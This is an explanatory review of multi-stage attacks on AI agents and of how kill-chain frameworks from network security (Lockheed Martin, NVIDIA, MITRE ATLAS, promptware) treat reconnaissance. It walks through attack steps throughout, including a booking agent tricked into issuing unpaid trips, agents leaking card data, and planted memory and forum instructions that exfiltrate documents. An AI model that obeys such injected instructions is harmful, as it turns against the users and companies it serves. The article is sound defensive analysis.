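# Multi-stage attacks on AI agents and the role of reconnaissance

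## AI agents, prompt injection and attacks in stages

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, which lets it take actions as well as answer questions. When asked about flights to Lisbon, for example, an agent can search an airline's database, hold a seat and charge a card, while a chatbot only writes a reply. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which it observes its surroundings, decides what to do next, acts and then observes again. The action might be a web request, an edit to a file or a command to the operating system. Some attackers target agents in stages, first gathering information about an agent's users, tools or instructions and then using it to tailor a manipulation to that agent.

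### One stream of text

Nearly everything that steers an agent is text. The developer writes a system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, and adds a tool schema for each tool, which describes what the tool does and what inputs it takes. The user's message follows. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short text with the tool's name and inputs. Ordinary software outside the model runs the call and adds the result to the model's input as more text. Many agents also have a memory, meaning notes from earlier sessions that the software inserts when a new session begins.

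OpenAI (2025) published the exact layout that its gpt-oss models use. In a worked example about the weather in San Francisco, a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) contains the developer's instruction about tone, the schema of the weather tool, the user's question, the model's reasoning, the tool call and the returned temperature. Special markers show where each message starts and which role it belongs to. When instructions conflict, the roles have this order of authority: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. (What most people call the system prompt goes in the developer message.) Tool results come last, so a web page that the agent fetches should never override the user who asked for it.

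The markers are a convention that the model has learned, though, and nothing in its architecture enforces them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how far the convention holds. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise which role's markers surrounded a passage. They used the same passages for every role, so the wording could not reveal the answer. They then tested the probes on a conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the probes classified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% without any markers and 85% when the entire conversation was marked as the user's, so the result depended on how the text sounded rather than on its markers. The same measure predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an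 agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion about roles to 70% where they found the most.

### Injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model treats an attacker's instructions as its own. The name comes from SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a field meant for data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains where the analogy fails. Developers can prevent SQL injection with queries that fix in advance what is command and what is data. They can't do the same with a language model, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection, and advises developers to limit what a manipulated agent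 could do.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the agent. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in content that the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a job applicant's CV. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties in the indirect case: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults during the task. The attacker controls part of what the source supplies and doesn't need to communicate with the agent directly. A direct attack usually targets the company that runs the agent, or that company's data, while an indirect attack can turn the agent against the user it is working for. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) stresses the distinction between the presence of an injection and the success of an attack, since the model may read the planted instruction and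 still carry on with its task.

A jailbreak is input that makes a model do what it was trained or told to refuse. Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. In the definitions that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, whereas jailbreaking targets the model's own safety filters. Usage still varies, and Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a vendor's article, notes that two standard references, the OWASP list of risks and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. A customer who persuades a shop's agent to ignore its refund rules has arguably carried out both a jailbreak and an injection. But many indirect injections need no jailbreak,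 because they ask for actions the model was never trained to refuse, such as forwarding an email.

### An attack on a booking agent

A travel company might have an agent that can look up reservations, edit them and book trips, with a system prompt that requires it to confirm payment before booking. In one chat, an attacker posing as a customer learns which tools the agent has, including the one that edits reservations. In another, the attacker learns that before booking, the agent checks one particular entry in the reservation record. The attacker then makes a request that causes this entry to look right when the agent checks it, and the agent books a trip that nobody has paid for. The attacker needed information from both earlier chats to make that request without guessing.

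*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), from the security firm Tenable, describes a test in which the firm's researchers built an AI travel agent with Microsoft's no-code tool for making agents and loaded it with fake customer records. The agent would not list its tools when asked directly, but it did when the researchers rephrased the request as a known kind of prompt injection. They later got it to cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, because its permission to edit a reservation also covered the price. Tenable sells products for securing AI systems. Its researchers also knew the agent's tools before they asked, because they had built it, so the test doesn't show whether an outsider would have needed the list.

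### Turns, attempts, tool calls and stages

An attack on an AI agent can involve many turns, many attempts, many tool calls or many stages. Any of these can occur without the others, but accounts of such attacks tend to treat them as the same thing.

A turn is one message to the model and its response. Many turns don't necessarily indicate an attack, since a customer might spend twelve messages choosing between two hotels. The number of turns can also understate how many messages an attacker sent. *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the attacker a budget of $N$ turns but allows $K_t$ queries within turn $t$, so the victim model may receive up to $\sum_{t=1}^{N} K_t$ messages. An attacker with five turns and ten tries at each could send fifty messages and still report a five-turn jailbreak. An attack can also take many turns without adapting to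 the agent's replies. *AgentLAB* (2026), a set of tests for agents, treats spreading a task over several turns and tailoring each message to the agent's replies as separate properties. In its results, extra turns raised success more than extra rounds of refinement did.

An attempt is one complete try at an attack, whether it takes one turn or many. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and it is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is counted per attempt or per target. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, which has since been superseded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The cumulative success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.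 Eight independent attempts at 17.8% would already give about 79%, so the need for 200 suggests that attacks succeeded quickly in some test scenarios and hardly at all in others. Repeated attempts can raise the cumulative success rate even if the attacker learns nothing from them.

An agent may make many tool calls for harmless reasons. One that compares fares may make thirty to answer a single question. In Tenable's test, the agent had a tool that fetched one reservation at a time. When the researchers asked for several reservations, the agent called the tool once for each and returned them all in one reply, including credit card details. This data leak involved several tool calls in one turn, and none of the calls depended on another.

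An attack chain is a series of steps in which a later step depends on what an earlier one achieved or revealed. The attack on the booking agent is a chain, and it would still be one if each chat lasted a single turn and the attacker made no failed attempts. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that real incidents rarely result from one flaw, and gives the example of an attacker who uses an agent's messaging tool to trick someone into revealing a password that a cloud tool will then accept. Gradual jailbreaks are less obviously chains. *MT-JailBench* (2026) says their early turns can build up context and coax the model into a cooperative state, as well as obtain information. The last message would fail without that groundwork, so such a jailbreak counts as a chain even when the attacker has learned nothing along the way.

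An agent's memory lets an attack chain stretch across sessions. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) states that an attacker has to "win" in a single prompt if the agent has no memory, but can stage an attack over time if it does. The danger is persistence, the survival of malicious instructions beyond the session in which they arrived. Microsoft's contrast is a little too sharp, because the attacker can also remember things between sessions. Someone can question the booking agent on Monday and exploit the answers on Friday, even if the agent forgets every conversation when it ends.

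### Reconnaissance

The two opening chats with the booking agent were reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a target to choose or shape a later step of an attack. Network security borrowed the word from the military. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' behaviour, uses it for actively or passively gathering information that can help attackers target a victim.

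Attackers may study three main aspects of an AI agent, which are its users, its tools and its prompts. Useful details about users include their names, their roles, whom they write to and what they would find plausible. ATT&CK already lists employees' names and email addresses among the information attackers gather, and these help to make a lure believable. MITRE's *Tool Definitions*, an entry in ATLAS, its companion catalogue for AI systems, explains that attackers can learn from a list of tools what the agent can do, which data it can reach and which routes could carry that data out, such as the ability to send email. Among the prompts, the system prompt matters most. According to MITRE's *Discover LLM System Information*, knowing how a developer has instructed a model helps an attacker to write malicious prompts for it.

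Reconnaissance can happen before or after an attacker gains access to an agent. In reconnaissance before access, the attacker gathers information directly, before any malicious instruction has reached the victim's agent. In reconnaissance from inside, injected instructions make the compromised agent report on its own surroundings. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) places reconnaissance after the injected text has got in and a jailbreak has loosened the model's restrictions. ATLAS uses the heading "discovery", which PromptRiskDB reproduces, for information gathering after a compromise. Both kinds of reconnaissance can occur in a single conversation. Tenable's plain question about tools was reconnaissance before access, but the rephrased version was already an injection, and the list it produced was the agent's report from inside.

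An attacker could begin by asking the booking agent "what can you do?", as a customer might, and would get the same answer. MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration* includes asking an agent about its tools among attackers' techniques. OpenClaw's *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, part of the threat model for an open-source agent, also lists the question as a threat. It names no specific mitigation and rates the remaining risk as low because the tools are generally documented anyway.

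The definition covers this case, but it depends on the purpose of the question, which the wording doesn't reveal. An investigator who knows about the fraudulent booking can work out why the question was asked, but a monitor that has only the question can't. Older forms of reconnaissance are hard to detect for the same reason. MITRE's *Gather Victim Org Information* (2020) warns that such activity is very common and causes many false alarms, and suggests that defenders look at neighbouring stages instead. A honeypot, a decoy system set up to record whoever probes or attacks it, avoids part of the problem because it has no real customers.

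A customer might ask an agent a question out of curiosity and, a week later, short of money, use the answer to cheat the company. This is not reconnaissance under the definition above, because the customer had no later step in mind when asking. The attack is still a chain, because the fraud depended on what the agent had disclosed. Dependence is easier to establish than purpose, since one can repeat the last step without the earlier information and see whether it still works.

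### What tests and monitors might miss

Developers commonly check an agent with single-turn evaluation, which gives the model one attack message or one poisoned document and scores the result. *STAC* (2025), a study of attacks that string together harmless-looking tool calls, observes that earlier work on agent security dealt mainly with single-turn attacks, although multi-turn attacks had proved much more effective against chatbots. This suggests that single-turn tests may miss attack chains, but it doesn't establish that they do. A single-turn test can cover a whole chain if one poisoned document makes the agent inspect its tools and then act on what it finds. It can't cover the attack on the booking agent, because the last request in that attack only makes sense to someone who already knows the check.

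Extra turns also do not always help the attacker. *APort Vault* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on agents that authorise payments. With the model as the only safeguard, one family of attacks produced 1 unpermitted transfer in 2,184 single-turn cases and 112 in 2,183 multi-turn cases, while results for the other families barely changed. Messages classed as reconnaissance produced no unpermitted transfers in 812 single-turn and 789 multi-turn cases. This is unsurprising, because counting transfers does not measure what an attacker learned.

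The other question is whether monitoring can catch a chain while it is under way. A monitor can read an agent's trajectory, the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results in a task. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) describes a design, not yet built, based on the premise that every call in a sequence can look legitimate while the sequence as a whole does not. David C is hopeful that failed tool calls could reveal the early stages, because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks. The attacker in the booking example made no failed calls and spread the work over three chats, so a monitor would have to connect the chats to see the whole chain. Defenders of computer networks have long faced intruders who work this way, and they usually respond with the kill chain, a model that divides an attack into ordered stages so that defenders can interrupt it at any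 of them.

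## Kill-chain models from network security to AI agents

The term "kill chain" comes from military targeting. American doctrine divides an attack into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and calls them a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) applied the idea to computer intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. All three worked for Lockheed Martin, a defence contractor targeted by patient, well-funded intruders. Military planners want every step of their own attack to succeed, but Lockheed Martin's defenders wanted to find the steps at which an intrusion could be stopped.

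### Seven stages and the defences against them

Hutchins and colleagues divided an intrusion into seven stages and listed defences against each in a table. These are the stages, with the table's entries for detecting the intruder and denying them the step.

| Stage | What the intruder does | Detect | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets, for instance by collecting email addresses from conference proceedings | Web analytics | Firewall rules |
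| Weaponization | Packs malicious code into a file such as a PDF | Network intrusion detection | Network intrusion prevention |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the target by email, website or USB stick | A vigilant user | Proxy filter |
| Exploitation | Gets the code to run, through a software flaw or by tricking the user | Intrusion detection on the computer | Patching |
| Installation | Installs a backdoor to stay inside | Intrusion detection on the computer | Confining programs to part of the file system |
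| Command and control | Sends orders to the backdoor from an outside server | Network intrusion detection | Firewall rules |
| Actions on objectives | Steals or alters data, or moves on to other machines | Audit logs | None listed |

The original table has four more columns, for disrupting, degrading, deceiving and destroying. Against command and control, for example, a defender can slow or redirect the intruder's connection. The "destroy" column is empty. Organisations that fill in such a table for their own networks can see which stages are undefended. Hutchins and colleagues intended the table partly as a guide to spending.

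They also wanted defenders to investigate the stages of an attack that they hadn't seen. If an alarm goes off at the installation stage, delivery and exploitation have already succeeded, and analysts should work backwards to find out how. If a filter blocks a malicious email, analysts should still open the attachment and work out what would have happened next, because it may contain an exploit that the attacker will deliver differently in the next email.

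This proved useful in March 2009. On the 3rd, five people received an email about a conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The attached PDF exploited a flaw that Adobe had announced but not yet patched, and displayed a harmless document while it installed a backdoor. The document was an exact copy of one on the institute's website, so the analysts knew the intruder had done reconnaissance there. The next day the same sender emailed about a missile defence conference. The malicious code and its encryption key were the same, but the intruder had connected to the webmail service from a new internet address, which the analysts recorded.

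An email on 23 March looked quite different from the earlier ones. It promised celebrities without make-up, came from a new sender, went to new recipients and carried a PowerPoint file with an exploit that neither Microsoft nor the defenders had seen before. Although the intruder had replaced the exploit, the hardest part of the attack to replace, they had reused the internet address recorded on 4 March and the same backdoor. The defenders stopped the attack ten days before Microsoft publicly acknowledged the flaw.

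Hutchins and colleagues call such traces indicators, meaning pieces of information that objectively describe an intrusion, such as an address, a file's fingerprint or a pattern of behaviour. Their case shows that indicators from one attempt can expose another, but it is a single case that the defenders picked from their own files. The defenders couldn't have linked an attempt that shared no indicators with the earlier ones, and might not have noticed it at all.

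### The argument for breaking one link

The paper's best-known claim is that an intruder has to complete every stage, while "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". Hutchins and colleagues conclude that determined intruders have no inherent advantage. Security people often assume instead that an attacker needs to find only one hole while a defender has to guard them all.

They give no probabilities, but it is easy to try some. Suppose an attack has five stages, the defender detects each with probability 0.3, and any detection stops the attack. If the detections are independent, the attack escapes with probability

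$$(1-0.3)^5 = 0.7^5 \approx 0.17.$$

Five detectors, one at each stage, that each catch 30% of attacks will together stop 83% if they fail independently. If an evasion that works at one stage works at all of them, the five detectors stop only 30%, the same as a single detector.

Reality is probably somewhere in between. Imagine that half of all attackers are skilled and each detector catches them 10% of the time, while the other half are clumsy and each detector catches them 50% of the time. Every detector still catches 30% of attacks on average, but the share that escapes all five is now

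$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5^5) \approx 0.31,$$

nearly double the figure under full independence. About 95% of the attacks that get through come from the skilled half. Extra stages also help less than they seem to. With ten stages, full independence would let through under 3% of attacks, but the mixed population of attackers would still get about 17% through.

So the argument depends mostly on independence, meaning that an attacker who has evaded one defence is no more likely to evade the next. Whether this holds for an AI agent depends on the defences. A developer might use the same language model to screen incoming documents, proposed tool calls and outgoing replies, in which case a disguise that gets past one check may well get past the others. Combining screening with a hard limit on what the agent's tools can do comes closer to independence, since the limit doesn't depend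 on how any text is worded.

The argument also assumes that attackers must complete every stage. An attacker who can skip two of the five stages escapes detection with probability $0.7^3$, or 34%, even if the detectors are independent. The argument further assumes a single attempt, although attackers can keep trying.

Hutchins and colleagues argue that defenders learn from repeated attempts. Each email in March 2009 gave the analysts something to look for in the next. Intruders, they argue, must reuse tools and infrastructure to keep their costs down, so persistence becomes a liability. This seems less certain for attacks on AI agents. Rewording a message takes almost no effort, and opening a new account on a public service often takes little more, so the attacker may leave few recurring traces. The server that receives stolen data is harder to change, so defenders might do better to look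 for that.

### Criticisms and two successors

*What is the Cyber Kill Chain?*, by the security software vendor CrowdStrike, notes that attackers often skip or combine some of the seven stages, particularly early ones, which leaves defenders less time to react. Someone who logs in with a stolen password, for example, doesn't need to package malicious code or install a backdoor. CrowdStrike adds that the model's popularity may also help attackers by giving them an idea of how organisations arrange their defences.

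*Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain* (Engel, 2014) calls the model potentially harmful because it encourages defenders to focus on the network perimeter and on keeping malware out. Six of the seven stages describe how an intruder gets in and establishes control. The last, actions on objectives, covers everything afterwards, which might include weeks of moving from machine to machine. This criticism matters for AI agents because they often have no perimeter in the usual sense. The booking agent in the earlier example talks to strangers all day, so an attacker can reach it without malware.

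The early stages are also hard to see. Lockheed Martin's analysts could not watch an intruder read conference proceedings or build a malicious PDF at home, and they inferred the reconnaissance of March 2009 only after the emails had arrived. Agents may improve the defender's position, because an attacker who questions an agent leaves a record in the company's logs, even if the question looks like an ordinary customer's.

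MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue groups attackers' behaviour into tactics, which are goals such as gaining access or stealing data, and lists techniques for achieving each. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the section on company networks has grown to 15 tactics and 227 techniques, and the October release added techniques that focus on AI. Microsoft notes that ATT&CK uses stages similar to those of the kill chain but doesn't put them in a linear order. It can therefore describe an attack that jumps between stages or starts in the middle. But it doesn't explain how one step leads to another, so it has no equivalent of the argument that breaking one link stops the attack.

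In *The Unified Kill Chain*, Paul Pols combined the two approaches into a model of an attack from beginning to end, and sought to restore the sequence without making it rigid. The model began as a master's thesis and has 18 stages, which Packt's *The Unified Kill Chain* sorts into three groups: gaining an initial foothold, spreading through the network and acting on objectives. Pols gave separate stages to social engineering (manipulating people) and pivoting, in which an intruder uses one compromised machine to reach others. According to RootGuard's *Using The Unified Kill Chain Model to Analyse Individual Cyber Attacks*, an attack may skip stages, repeat them or take them out of order.

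That flexibility changes what defenders need to block. In a strict chain, blocking any one step stops the attack, but if attackers have several routes to the same goal, defenders need to block a step that all the routes share or one step on every route. *Unified Kill Chain* therefore recommends layered defences at the stages that occur most often, rather than trying to stop every attack as early as possible.

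The booking agent shows why. The attacker learned about the agent's payment check by asking, but might also have found it in the company's help pages or by making a few failed bookings. Training the agent not to reveal the check closes only the first route, and all of them still end with the agent calling the booking tool. If that tool verified the payment with the bank instead of relying on an editable entry in the reservation, knowing about the check would help the attacker very little.

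### NVIDIA's AI Kill Chain

NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, published in September 2025, describes a five-stage kill chain for applications built on AI models. The attacker first studies the system (recon), then places malicious input where the model will process it (poison). Once the model reads that input, its output starts to serve the attacker's purposes (hijack). The attacker gets the malicious input into a chat history, a memory or a shared database so that it lasts (persist). Finally, the model's output causes something outside the model, such as a payment or a leak (impact).

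Attacks on agents add a loop to the kill chain, in which the attacker can use a hijacked agent to poison more data sources, replace the agent's goals, or make it fetch new instructions on each pass. Intruders in Lockheed Martin's model needed a backdoor and a server for this kind of control, but an agent that can browse the web can already fetch instructions.

NVIDIA suggests that an attacker in the recon stage wants to know:

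- by what routes their own data can reach the model
- which tools, servers and other functions the application uses and whether any are exploitable
- which open-source libraries it contains
- where its guardrails (filters on what goes in and out) apply, and how they work
- what kinds of memory it has

These five questions are more specific than the 2011 definition of reconnaissance as "research, identification and selection of targets." Hutchins and colleagues were mostly concerned with whom an intruder would email, whereas NVIDIA's attacker has already chosen the target and wants to know how its parts fit together. None of the questions is about the application's users, although an attacker planning an indirect injection might well want to know what those users are likely to ask.

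The recommended defences against reconnaissance are to limit access to authorised users, remove revealing details from error messages and other output, monitor for probing, and train models to resist attempts to extract information from them. But a company can't restrict a customer service agent to trusted staff, and monitoring does little against polite questions. Removing details from output also doesn't stop an attacker from reading public documentation, which often exists for libraries and product features, without interacting with the system.

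NVIDIA works through an example with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. The attacker first learns from the documentation that the database holds valuable information behind access controls. The attacker also tests the application and finds that it collects comments from a public forum, lets hidden characters through to the model and has a web page that might provide a way to get data out. The attacker then writes a forum post with hidden instructions, and the application copies the post into its database.

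Later, another user asks about a related topic. The search returns the post along with internal documents, and the hidden instructions make the model encode those documents in its answer. When the user's browser displays the answer, it sends the data to the attacker's server. Persistence takes no extra effort, because the post stays in the database and can affect the next user. The loop doesn't apply here, because this application follows a fixed sequence and doesn't choose its own actions.

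Some of the suggested defences are more likely than others to fail together. Filtering forum posts and running a prompt-injection detector both rely on recognising malicious text, so one good disguise might defeat both. Processing the forum posts separately from the internal documents prevents a hijacked model from leaking those documents, because it never receives them. A browser policy that blocks requests to unknown servers doesn't depend on the text at all, and would stop this particular leak even if the attacker knew everything about the application. By the earlier arithmetic, adding one of these structural measures would probably help more than adding a second filter.

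The example is constructed, so it can't show how often real attackers do this much research or whether any of the defences works in practice. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest, since it recommends its own guardrail and jailbreak detection products. The example does show that the recon and poison stages overlap. The attacker already tries out injections during recon to see what happens, and NVIDIA describes direct prompt injection, which belongs to the poison stage, as useful for probing. A defender who sees a failed injection can't tell from that alone whether it was an attack or a test for a later one.

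### Reconnaissance and discovery in ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has tactics without a fixed order, as ATT&CK does. The July 2026 release has sixteen tactics, two of which are mainly about gathering information. Reconnaissance is for planning future operations, and Discovery comes after a compromise, as it does in ATT&CK.

The Reconnaissance techniques include scanning for public chat agents, emailing an organisation's service addresses to see whether an AI agent answers, and finding out which data sources a retrieval system uses. The main Discovery technique for agents is Discover AI Agent Configuration, which covers the data an agent can reach, its tools, the events that trigger it (such as an incoming email) and the paths in its software through which a user's text could run as code. MITRE added most of this in September 2025 with Zenity, a security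 company that had compiled its own matrix of attacks on agents.

The division only partly matches the one between reconnaissance before access and reconnaissance from inside. MITRE classifies asking an agent about its tools as Discovery, although a customer can ask a public agent that question without compromising anything. Yet when researchers probed Google's Gemini to understand how it selects and runs agents, MITRE recorded the step as Reconnaissance. An attacker could also learn about the tools from a publicly exposed configuration file. MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration* describes this technique, which ATLAS lists under a third tactic, Resource Development, covering the materials an attacker collects for later use.

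ATLAS lists obtaining a system prompt twice, once under Discovery and once under Exfiltration. Both labels may be right, since the prompt can help an attacker plan the next step and can also be a trade secret worth stealing. But a count of "Discovery" in incidents coded with ATLAS would combine harmless-looking questions from outside with actions by an attacker who already controls the agent. Separating the two requires going back to the descriptions.

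ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains the grades, which rise from Feasible to Demonstrated to Realized. Realized means that attackers have used the technique in real incidents. In the July 2026 release, Discover AI Agent Configuration, its four sub-techniques and the discovery of system prompts are all Demonstrated, while the corresponding system prompt technique under Exfiltration is only Feasible. Sending data out through an agent's tools is Realized. Active Scanning is also Realized, but it includes ordinary network scans that have nothing to do with agents.

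Taken at face value, these labels mean that researchers had repeatedly shown how to study an agent before attacking it, but MITRE had not yet classed any real attacker as having done so. Real attackers may rarely bother, or their reconnaissance may go undetected because a question in a chat log is harder to notice than stolen data. The labels don't show which explanation is right.

### Models without a separate reconnaissance stage

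Other kill chains for agents mostly rename or regroup these stages, but a few differ on whether reconnaissance is a stage at all. Pillar Security's *The AI Kill Chain* argues that an attacker can pack reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery into a single piece of content. In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to read an issue (a problem report) in a software project. Without further action by anyone, the agent follows instructions planted in the issue, reads a file of passwords and keys, and sends the contents to the attacker.

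Pillar Security, which sells protection against such attacks, says that most of those it carried out itself followed this pattern. If so, a defender has seconds rather than weeks between stages and can't rely on analysts to connect the clues. But the agent still has to open the issue, read the file and contact the outside server, and ordinary software can refuse any of these tool calls. The attacker may skip the research stage. Coding agents commonly can read files and reach the internet, so an attacker can guess that a target's agent can too, and plant the same issue in many places.

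The four-stage model in *The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, 2026) omits reconnaissance. Its stages follow an agent's own cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. The attacker first contaminates what the agent reads, then corrupts its reasoning, then uses its identity to influence other agents, and finally causes harm that can't be undone. The third stage is a real addition, because a trusted agent can pass on a malicious request under its own valid credentials. But the model's only support is one constructed scenario of financial fraud, and a defender who used the model alone would have nowhere to record what the attacker had learned beforehand.

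The promptware kill chain has a reconnaissance stage but places it after the break-in. All these models can describe the same attack, but they would lead to different answers about whether and when reconnaissance occurred.

### From a list of stages to evidence

A framework is most useful as a list of places to look for weaknesses. The developer of the booking agent could go through NVIDIA's stages and notice, before an attacker does, that one tool can edit the entry that another tool trusts. A framework can also help to compare attacks. In an investigation of the open-source agent OpenClaw, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks to ATLAS and looked for choke points, which are techniques that attackers rely on. Such a search covers only mapped attacks, and even if they all share a technique, there might be a substitute that no attacker has needed yet.

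Written records of attacks may not show how often each stage occurs, because they may leave stages out. ATLAS describes a demonstration against Lena, Lenovo's customer service chatbot, in eleven steps. The researchers used one message to the chatbot to plant code that would later run in a support worker's browser and steal access to the worker's session. ATLAS lists none of the steps as Reconnaissance or Discovery. But the researchers tailored the message to the format that Lenovo's server expected, so they presumably learned that format somewhere. MITRE may not have known how they learned it, or may not have considered it worth a step. Either way, anyone tallying the steps would count this as an attack without reconnaissance.

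A stage's place in the sequence also doesn't prove that it was necessary. If the booking agent refused to list its tools, an attacker might assume that it can edit reservations, since most such agents can. Researchers can test whether a stage is necessary by blocking it and running the attack again, letting the attacker adapt. Some of the software for such tests is in development. MITRE (2026) reports that its researchers have written initial code to replay attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, and plan to release it publicly.

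## A review of thirty-six attacks, stage by stage

*The Promptware Kill Chain*, by Schneier and colleagues, records the stages of 36 attacks on applications built on language models in its second version, published in February 2026. The attacks date from February 2023 to January 2026. More than half went through at least four of the kill chain's seven stages, but only one included reconnaissance. That figure depends heavily on what the researchers counted as reconnaissance, so it may not mean that attackers rarely study an AI agent before they exploit it.

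### Seven stages and what each one needs

They use "promptware" to mean any text, image or audio input that an attacker designs to make a language model misuse the permissions of the application around it. They regard it as a kind of malware, and the stages follow the life cycle of the malicious input.

| Stage | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's input through direct or indirect prompt injection | A route for untrusted content |
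| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do what it would otherwise refuse | Initial access; unnecessary if the model would comply anyway |
| Reconnaissance | The injected prompt makes the model describe its assets, connected services and abilities | Initial access and any jailbreak it required; optional |
| Persistence | The instructions settle in a memory or database that the application will read again | An application that stores content |
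| Command and control | The model fetches new orders from a source that the attacker controls | Persistence and internet access; optional |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other users, devices or applications | The application's existing connections and permissions |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data or money, runs code or causes other harm | The agent's tools, its permissions and how much it does without asking anyone |

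Command and control has the clearest dependency, because the model will stop checking for new instructions unless the order to check stays in place. Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this stage against ChatGPT in October 2024, using a malicious web page to plant an entry in the chatbot's long-term memory. From then on, ChatGPT visited a public page at the start of each conversation and followed whatever instructions Rehberger had posted there. Deleting the memory entry would have stopped these visits.

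Persistence comes in two forms. Applications add long-term memories to every conversation, so instructions hidden in a memory always reach the model. An email or document in a searchable store reaches the model only when a search retrieves it, which becomes less likely as newer material accumulates. The second form gives attackers a reason to research what users tend to ask beforehand, because they could then word the planted text to match those questions. The promptware kill chain has no stage for this research.

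### Why reconnaissance comes third

Schneier and colleagues released the first version in January 2026. It had five stages and treated command and control as an advanced form of persistence. In the February version, they made command and control a separate stage and added a reconnaissance stage. They also replaced a table of seven attacks with the survey of 36 and reviewed defences against each stage.

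The extra stages made the attacks look less complete. One of the seven attacks in January was *Invitation Is All You Need*, in which researchers used a calendar invitation to make Google's assistant stream video of its user over Zoom. It went through all five stages, and Schneier and colleagues cited it as a demonstration of the complete kill chain. In February, the same attack went through only five of the seven stages, and none of the 36 attacks went through all seven.

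In an essay published three days after the second version, Schneier and colleagues explain why reconnaissance comes after the break-in. Conventional malware writers usually study a target first, but a promptware attacker can use the injected prompt to make the model describe its own surroundings. The attack then proceeds without the attacker's help and without alerting the victim.

This approach suits an attacker who can't question the agent directly, such as someone who emails a company and never sees the assistant that reads the message. It works only if the model can reason about its situation and has useful facts in its input, such as the system prompt and tool schemas.

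The reconnaissance stage in the promptware kill chain covers only reconnaissance from inside, whereas NVIDIA and MITRE also include research done beforehand. Questioning a public chatbot and later using the answers in an injection therefore does not count as reconnaissance in the promptware kill chain.

### How far the attacks got

The survey's results by period are as follows.

| Period | Attacks | 2 stages | 3 stages | 4 stages | 5 stages | Share with 4 or more |
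|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 58% |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 71% |

The numbers are too small to give much support to the steady evolution towards longer attacks that Schneier and colleagues see. The jump after 2023 depends on three cases. If two of the three-stage attacks from 2024 had gone one stage further, the share for that year would have been 75%, higher than in the period that followed.

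The targets also changed. An attacker can't plant anything in a chatbot's memory if it has none, or use the chatbot to reach other applications if it isn't connected to them. No attack from 2023 achieved persistence or lateral movement, while 12 of the 21 most recent attacks achieved persistence and 8 achieved lateral movement. Attackers would have produced longer chains even with the same skills, because there was more for them to reach, though they may also have become more sophisticated.

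Only two attacks had command and control: Rehberger's and the January 2026 Reprompt attack on Microsoft Copilot. In several others, the injected prompt caused an agent to run code, and the attacker then took over the computer with ordinary malware. Schneier and colleagues don't count these because the control runs outside the model. Their definition of reconnaissance also excludes anything attackers learn other than through the model.

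Schneier and colleagues give three different counts of attacks with four or more stages: "at least" 21 in the abstract, 15 in the introduction, and 22 when the rows of their table are added up. The most recent period contains 21 attacks, of which 15 had four or more stages, so someone may have copied the first two figures from that row by mistake. The text and the table also differ by one on how many attacks from 2024 reached five stages. These discrepancies don't change the general picture, but other researchers have repeated the abstract's figure. Narayan and colleagues, for example, cite 21 of 36 as part of their argument for their monitoring design.

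### The one attack with reconnaissance

The exception among the 36 is the Advanced PromptWare Threat, or APwT, of August 2024. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) demonstrated it in *A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm*, using a shop's chatbot they had built in a lab. Reconnaissance already follows a jailbreak in that study, and Nassi also co-wrote the promptware paper, so the later paper's order probably comes from the earlier one.

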